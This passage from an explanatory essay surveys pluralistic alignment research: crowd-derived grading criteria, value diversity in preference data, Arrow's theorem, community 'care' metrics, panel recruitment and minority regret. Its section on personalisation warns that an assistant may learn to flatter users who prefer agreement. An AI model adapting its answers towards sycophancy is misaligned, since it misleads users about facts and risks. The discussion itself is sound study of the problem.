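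To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the requests. Of these, 685 came from the original panel and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. When two replies had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When everyone's rankings were averaged, the scores predicted the order of about 75% of the pairs. Averaging removes many individual differences, so criteria from a crowd should predict that crowd's average ranking better than the rankings of its individual members, whom the assistant talks to one at a time.

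Another advantage of the criteria is that outsiders can inspect them. In one example, a parent asks for help explaining "our beliefs on being gay" to a child. The core criteria include encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, avoiding personal opinions, and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The last two are hard to reconcile. Two versions of GPT-5 got the point for the third, although one mostly left the family's belief as a blank for the parent to fill in. A reader can dispute that mark, or remove the criterion and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

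### Why the replies must differ

Researchers at Meta found a problem that a larger panel cannot solve. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports two separate studies: a survey of 15,000 people and Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 3,603 annotators.

The polling company YouGov recruited the survey's participants to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers selected three of the replies to differ in values, usually along one of the World Values Survey's two axes, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The fourth was a standard reply from Meta's Llama.

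People in all five countries varied widely in the values they preferred. Many were near the middle, and sizeable numbers leaned in every direction. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' results fell on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. In Hindi, some models' results shifted towards traditional and survival values.

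This narrowness weakens preference data, because raters can express a value only when the replies differ on it. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. If each reply had the same chance of doing so, that chance would be about 4%, because 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by instructing one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", so that each reply made another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

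They then tested whether models could learn each kind of value from such data, using requests from PRISM, the earlier dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. Models fine-tuned towards a chosen value on independently written replies beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, which is roughly chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied replies did so about 70–90% of the time. Varied replies from one model worked better than PRISM's original replies from 21 models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these differences but does not show that it has learned what any real community wants.

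For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform. The annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same replies. Unlike the survey's participants, these annotators are not a nationally representative sample. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. Neither the survey nor Community Alignment includes anyone from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

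### What to do with the disagreement

Developers usually average conflicting judgements, as a reward model does when it pools everyone's votes. Averaging treats disagreement as error, but most of it isn't. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, with plain mistakes accounting for fewer than a quarter of these cases. Mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from genuine disagreement, since people also give inconsistent answers about values when they have no settled view.

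Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three alternatives to the average. An assistant can show several views, let users steer it towards one, or match the distribution of opinion in a population.

To show several views, the model would tell the daughter how people who stress independence and people who stress family duty would each see her situation. She would learn that the question is open, which she would not learn from reply A or reply B. The model must present only views that people actually hold, because it can easily invent a third position for variety. The daughter would also have more to read and would still have the whole decision to make, when she may have wanted help making it.

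If she can steer the assistant, she might say that in her family daughters look after their parents, and that she wants to do this without giving up her job. A good reply would take both as given. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the test is whether the reply is faithful to the view she specified, not merely whether it changes. If she writes "my family is Korean" and gets a lecture on obedience, the reply has changed but follows a stereotype. Steering also depends on her knowing she can ask, so most users will get the default reply.

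Matching the distribution, the easiest of the three to misunderstand, means that if 60% of a population prefers reply A, the assistant gives A 60% of the time. This is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice. Wu and Bodhwani also show that a perfect match for a whole population can hide large errors within groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer A, but the model gives A to the first group 20% of the time and to the second 80% of the time. Across both groups, 50% of people prefer A and the model gives A 50% of the time, so the match seems perfect. Yet a user would get the reply she prefers only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

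Correcting this error would raise the figure to 68%. Always giving each group the reply most of its members prefer would raise it to 80%, but the other 20% would never get the reply they prefer. Even with a larger survey, the developer must choose between pleasing more people and keeping the less popular reply available.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Someone might hope for a voting rule that settles such choices fairly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. If a group ranks three or more options, no rule for turning the members' rankings into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

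1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's ranking always prevails.

A small example shows the difficulty. Let reply C ask the daughter about her mother's health before giving any advice, and suppose three raters rank the replies as follows:

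| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model must give each reply a single score, and scores cannot rank replies in a cycle, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model would then predict a 50% chance that either reply in a pair is preferred, although two-thirds of the raters agree on each pair.

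The theorem does not show that consultation is pointless. It does not apply when there are only two options, because a majority vote then meets all the conditions. Majority voting also produces no cycles if everyone's views fit along one line, with each person liking options less the further they are from her favourite. The line might run from refusing the mother, through sharing the care, to moving home.

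Ratings such as CoVal's carry more information than rankings. They can avoid the theorem's conclusion if one person's 8 means the same as another's, but nothing in the data guarantees this. Group-aware consensus avoids that conclusion by giving up the third condition. The votes on all the statements determine the opinion groups, so votes on other statements can affect which of two statements scores higher.

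Showing several views or letting users steer avoids the need for a single ranking, although someone must still choose the default and which views to show. The theorem rules out the claim that a company counted the answers without adding its own judgement. A company can choose a reasonable rule, publish it, and explain which condition it gave up.

### The 6-Pack of Care

All these projects collect judgements from many people and send them to a company that trains one model. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI propose that the communities that use a system make these judgements instead. Their "6-Pack of Care" takes five principles from Tronto's care ethics and adds a sixth, symbiosis, meaning that a system should stay local and limited. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the 6-Pack as an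 invitation, not a finished framework.

A draft set of measures gives each principle one main public test.

| Principle | What a community would check |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Which affected groups are missing from the record or badly under-represented |
| Responsibility | What share of obligations have a named owner who keeps to the published terms |
| Competence | What share of audited decisions pass the safety checks and leave a usable trace |
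| Responsiveness | Whether people trust the system more after it has failed them and tried to put things right |
| Solidarity | Whether different groups take part in decisions and endorse them together |
| Symbiosis | Whether the system could hand over its work or shut down without people losing rights or services |

These tests avoid some of the faults of scoring single replies because the people affected do the judging, and they judge over time, including what happened after a mistake. The draft also has each community set a good-enough level and discourages raising scores above it, which reduces the temptation to train for the measure. If an assistant had told several members of a family carers' group to put themselves first, the group could apply the fourth test by asking those members some months later whether complaining had made any difference.

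But most of the tests assess how an institution runs a system, so an assistant could pass them while giving poor advice. The proposal also assumes a community that can agree on its own boundaries. The daughter belongs to her family, her town and perhaps a religious congregation, and each might judge the two replies differently.

The best-known trial comes from Taiwan. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang describes a wave of fraudulent advertisements in 2024 that used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 citizens, representative of the population, discussed the problem in groups of ten. Within months, parliament unanimously supported new laws. Tang writes that the advertisements were gone by 2025, but in a later speech Tang (2026) says they fell by 94% within a year.

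Either result would be impressive, but both figures come from an advocate of the method, and neither separates the effect of the discussions from the effect of the laws. The citizens also had an easier question than the daughter's, because almost nobody defends fraud. Most importantly, they helped make a law and did not train or judge an AI model, and the principles came afterwards.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*, a report on a meeting in March 2026, describes other examples, including a watch that alerts carers to a suspected seizure, a translation tool for Tibetan, and Weval, a platform where people write their own tests for AI systems. The report concludes that the approach faces no technological barrier. That conclusion is too strong, because none of these examples is an assistant for which a community has defined care. Weval comes closest, since carers could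 use it to test whether an assistant asks about the mother's health before giving advice. Speakers at the meeting warned of "care washing", in which a system appears caring without being motivated by care.

### People the panels miss

Consultation favours people who are easy to reach. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises trials of democratic methods by ten teams that the company funded. Most had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. A panel recruited online may therefore approve of a model more readily than the public would.

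Translation does not fully solve the problem. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions online and in person, but found that speech-recognition software struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which made it harder to record accurately what participants said in those languages.

Weighting the answers helps if a panel has too few older women, for example, but it cannot supply the views of people who are absent from the panel. It also works badly with small samples. If a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants. Even a random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

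Taiwan's approach is a better model because the organisers texted people chosen at random instead of waiting for volunteers. Another of OpenAI's teams, Ubuntu-AI, paid African artists and designers for contributing. Both methods cost more than an online panel, but a company has few other ways to learn what carers without internet access think.

### Minorities within the group

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus gives a dissenting group something close to a veto, but the worry about majority rule is still justified because the group must be large and distinct enough for the software, Polis, to find it. Polis found only two groups among 1,002 people, and it would have counted twenty participants who shared an unusual religion as part of one of them.

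OpenAI's teams had the same difficulty. In every session of one project, a few people felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting produced rules they strongly opposed. Still, with careful procedures, all the project's guidelines from American participants, even those on vaccines, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But support across political parties does not show that a policy treats every smaller group well.

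Majorities sometimes vote to protect minorities. Members of the American public added a principle on disability that Anthropic's constitution lacked, and presumably few of those who voted for it needed it themselves. But an assistant that followed local opinion could still tell a gay teenager that being gay is wrong, so communities that decide for themselves what counts as care need some limits that a vote cannot remove.

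Researchers can at least measure how much worse a shared model serves a minority than a model built for that minority would. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend this measure, called minority regret. If members of a group rate the shared model 5 out of 10 and their own model 8, the regret is 3 points. Xu and colleagues also suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions. An assistant that had to recommend one course to the daughter could also tell her who would disagree and why.

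### Personalisation and flattery

If no shared standard suits everyone, a company could fit the assistant to each user. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a related aim rather than a form of pluralism, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents the disagreement among many. Personalisation also brings back the danger of sycophancy, because the system may learn that a user prefers agreement.

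The danger depends on what the system adapts to. If the daughter says that duty to parents matters to her, an assistant can accept this as a starting point and still tell her that she has underestimated the cost of paid care. If it adapts to her thumbs-up ratings, it cannot distinguish her values from her wish to hear good news. Developers can reduce the risk by letting users state their values openly and by keeping facts and safety outside what users can adjust. Some risk will remain, because a user can state a value to get permission. For example, a man who says he believes in strict obedience may be asking for help in controlling his wife.

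Stated values can also go out of date. Many of OpenAI's teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. An assistant that remembered what the daughter said in anger about her mother in March could still base its advice to her on it in June.

### From the document to the model

A company can publish a better set of principles without producing a better assistant. *Collective Constitutional AI* provides the best evidence that public input can change a model, because the two models it compared differed only in their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers wrote some of their questions to bring out such differences, but the bias test was a standard one.

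A change in the expected direction does not show that a model is following a particular principle. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. The experiment also did not specify which principle should take priority when principles conflicted. A model that must be both helpful and impartial could give the daughter a firm recommendation or none.

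The gap is wider for OpenAI's consultation, because the company reported changes to the Model Spec but no comparison between models trained on the old and new versions. Later models may follow the new text, or they may keep behavior learned from pretraining and earlier preference data. Such behavior has proved hard to remove in other experiments.

A developer could check this with CoVal's criteria by training one model on each version of the Model Spec and testing the models on the requests where the panel had disagreed with it. The developer would then count how many of the panel's criteria each model satisfies. Hitzig and colleagues scored GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2 this way, but those two models differ in much more than the rules they were meant to follow.
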